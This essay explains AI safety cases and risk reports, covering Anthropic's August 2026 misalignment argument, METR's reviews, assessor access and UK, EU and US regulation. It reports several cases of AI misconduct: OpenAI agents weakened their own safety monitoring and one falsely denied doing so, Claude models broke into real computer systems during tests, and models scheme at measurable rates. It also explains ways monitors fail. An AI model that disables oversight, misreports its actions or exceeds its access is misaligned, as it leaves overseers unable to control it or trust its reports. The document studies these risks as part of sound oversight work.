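Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments at first and to need the others as models improved. They also described a fourth argument, in which developers defer to AI advisers that have already earned trust.

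### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined misalignment, meaning aims or habits that a model's developer did not intend, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). They concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's first full *Risk Report* (February 2026) based its argument on expectations drawn from earlier models and training incentives, and on tests of the current model's behaviour.

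The second edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), has a more elaborate argument. It covers models that existed by 15 July, including one the company had not released. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out. The argument has eight main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Main type of argument |
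|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |
| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Trustworthiness |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
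| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
| 7. The company has considered enough ways for harm to happen | Completeness |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment is low | Security |

The third claim is stronger than most of the evidence listed under it. Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its tests of these models. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on either the training these models received or its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. Taking all four together, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely".

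That step is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. In that case, if a badly misaligned model would look this good on any one of them 30% of the time, it would look this good on all four less than 1% of the time. But if Anthropic tested its earlier models in much the same way, a kind of misalignment that those tests can't detect would weaken at least two of the four at once. In the worst case, all four together are no stronger than one alone, and the figure stays at 30%.

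Anthropic deserves credit for listing defeaters of its own argument. It acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company also had Claude review the assessment. Claude may well spot gaps in the logic, but its approval is poor evidence that Claude models are trustworthy.

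### Why METR agreed, and how far

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on what the models could not yet do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

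They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is serious because, if the methods would have rated a dangerous model "low" as well as a safe one, the rating is very weak evidence that Anthropic's model is safe.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the argument can rely so heavily on a model's limited capability. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, a 10% chance that it is skilled enough to act on that misalignment covertly, and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail. If these are independent, the risk is 2% × 10% × 40%, or 1 in 1,250.

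A reviewer who gives the safeguards no credit still estimates the risk at 1 in 500. But if the next model is certain to have the covert skills, the risk rises to 1 in 125 with the safeguards unchanged. It would probably rise further, because a model that is good at hiding its actions is also more likely to pass alignment tests and evade monitoring.

Developers should also expect arguments based on limited capability to be the first to weaken. In Anthropic's report, this has already begun with a separate argument about AI automating AI research. According to the security commentary, the company's best task-based tests are saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the results no longer show an upper limit on what the models can do. Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk, but with less confidence than before.

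METR agreed with that rating too. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. A company may have good technical reasons to move a threshold, but a reviewer should then apply both the old and the new one to see whether the conclusion depends on the change.

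### Safeguards that were weaker than they looked

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the control claims too much, and could not have found out why.

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected a claim about its monitoring three days later. The revised version makes clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction matters because a component can pass its tests while the system fails. For example, if the component recognises 95% of suspicious actions but receives records of only half the agents' work, the system catches fewer than half of those actions.

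A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to the security commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help prevent chemical and biological misuse, and changed an earlier risk rating as a result. During those months, the company's argument relied on protection that was partly missing.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a more direct failure. Its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

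This is a defeater for a control claim, which assumes that the safeguard keeps working whatever the model does. The agent's motive doesn't matter, because weakened monitoring records just as little whether the agent meant well or was hostile. The false denial is also a reason to distrust the agent's account of its own work. A claim that the model cannot cause a catastrophe is less affected, because weakening a monitor is not itself a catastrophe, though it removes one obstacle to one.

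To restore the control claim, a developer would have to run the monitor somewhere agents have no permission to change and then test whether the agents can get that permission. Instructing the agents to leave the monitor alone would be much weaker, because the agents in these cases misread their instructions.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

METR's October review was fairly light and took place under the old terms. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, according to Akinai's Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access* (2026). OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

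| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What the developer can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report and nothing else | Veto them or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, though METR can disclose that it has done so |
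| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly everything the company's own risk team sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto them |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October and removed nothing from the review. The terms of the November assessment look better for the assessor, but Anthropic removed much more from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

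The assessors' different levels of access help explain why the two results differ. An assessor who sees only a written argument learns few trade secrets, so the company has little to remove. An assessor with more access reaches a better-informed conclusion but can publish a smaller share of the reasons for it. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

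Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish most of their evidence. She works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy methods that work, outside scientists reach their own conclusions, and everyone see which assessors are good. If assessors published only a one-line verdict, a company could choose a friendly assessor and nobody would be able to tell.

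*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these might require an accountant to decline an audit.

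METR's May 2026 review found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is evidence that METR does not simply approve what it reads. METR later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. But Gyges is right about authority, because a company can keep using a model after METR declares the company's argument inadequate. An assessor for a railway or a military aircraft works within a system where somebody else can refuse approval.

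Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the assessor writes anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have accessed the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found another set with internet access that the scan had not covered, and it contained a fourth incident.

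Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the original scan, though it depends on the first stage detecting every sign of internet access and on Claude correctly judging the behaviour of other Claude models.

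METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside those companies. A shared assessment makes it harder for each company to choose the questions on which it looks best.

### Should developers start from what a model can do?

Feakins and colleagues think that developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice that made safety cases useful. They reason that if the method deserves trust because of its record in nuclear power and aviation, AI developers must use the techniques behind that record to rely on it. All three authors work at York, where GSN originated, and Habli also helped write the BIG argument, so they have a stake in the established approach.

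Their main complaint is that developers in the papers they review mostly wait until a model is finished, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing badly wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not only because test aircraft didn't crash. For a model, the equivalent decisions include which data to remove before training, which training methods to avoid because they make its reasoning harder to read, and when to withdraw it from service.

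Critics also object that developers start from dangerous capabilities instead of searching systematically for hazards. A model that flatters its users may cause psychological harm without having any dangerous capability, and a list of capabilities would miss this. After identifying the hazards, developers should try to remove each one, reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and have a named person accept the remaining risk.

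That last step is often missing. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but an agent that schemes in 0.5% of 100,000 jobs would still do so 500 times. Somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable, because the percentage alone doesn't settle it.

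The paper also reads Hilton and colleagues as suggesting that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, and it disagrees. In its view, a more capable and opaque model needs a better organisation around it. The eleven-month classifier gap is a good example of why a company needs people whose job is to notice such gaps.

Developers have reasonable grounds for starting with capabilities. A general-purpose model has no single operating context from which to derive a list of hazards, and nobody can trace its behaviour to design decisions as an engineer can with an engine. Capability is also easier to test than intention. If a model can't do something even with expert help and good tools, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try. While the model lacks the capability, an inability argument needs fewer uncertain steps than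 any other, which is partly why METR could agree despite its doubts about everything else.

Anthropic's August report addresses some of the criticism. It covers training, use inside the company and an unreleased model, so its argument is not limited to the point of release. Its seventh claim is about whether the company has considered enough ways harm could happen, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want. But the report gives this claim about two pages, compared with about nine for the claim about covert capabilities. None of the eight claims is about whether staff have the time, skill and authority to act on a warning.

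Feakins and colleagues have not shown that their alternative works either. Their GSN example covers deception and help with weapons, with separate arguments for development, release and later use, but it has placeholders such as "X%" where results should be. Getting those results is the hard part, and would require many of the same capability and alignment tests.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company with a model ready to release could easily fall into the confirmation bias that Leveson feared. Feakins and colleagues reply that his objection applies to badly made safety cases, since making a good one involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

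Cotra's position is close to Greenblatt's. She thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so auditing a safety case now would be premature. She thinks outside investigators should instead form hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence for and against them.

The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Anthropic calls its document a risk report, and the risk rating in it can get worse, as it did in August. This is close to the "risk case" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod inquiry. Staff who can report a higher risk without failing at their task have less reason to explain it away. An explicit argument is still useful for deciding which evidence to collect. Without one, METR could not have distinguished the capability limits it found convincing from the safeguards it did not find convincing.

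### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The act does not require a safety case. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check what companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

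A weakness of this approach is that the company decides how much to promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Calvin also criticised the company for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended both choices as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when the science changes every few months, but without a commitment to slow down or stop, a failed safety argument has no fixed consequence.

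Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to producing something closer to a safety case. They must give regulators a report on each of their most capable models before releasing it in the EU. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions serve much the same purpose as the operating context in a railway safety case. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act's underlying duties, which are mandatory.

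Britain has no equivalent law for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. In October 2026, a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then representatives of four developers (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

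The committee published its first findings in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several correspond to parts of an assurance case that developers now provide only if they choose to:

- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Nobody has to verify a developer's safety claims independently.
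- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- Controls on training and internal use are insufficient.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee wants ministers to consider a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower rules for known risks. The government can reject these recommendations. Requiring evidence would achieve little unless the government first defined an acceptable level of risk, because developers would otherwise keep choosing the standard their own arguments have to meet.

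Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability for their models on to the organisations that deploy them, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. The track operator would then answer for its inspectors' rota and its closure rules, and the supplier would answer for a weakness in the model that no customer could have found.
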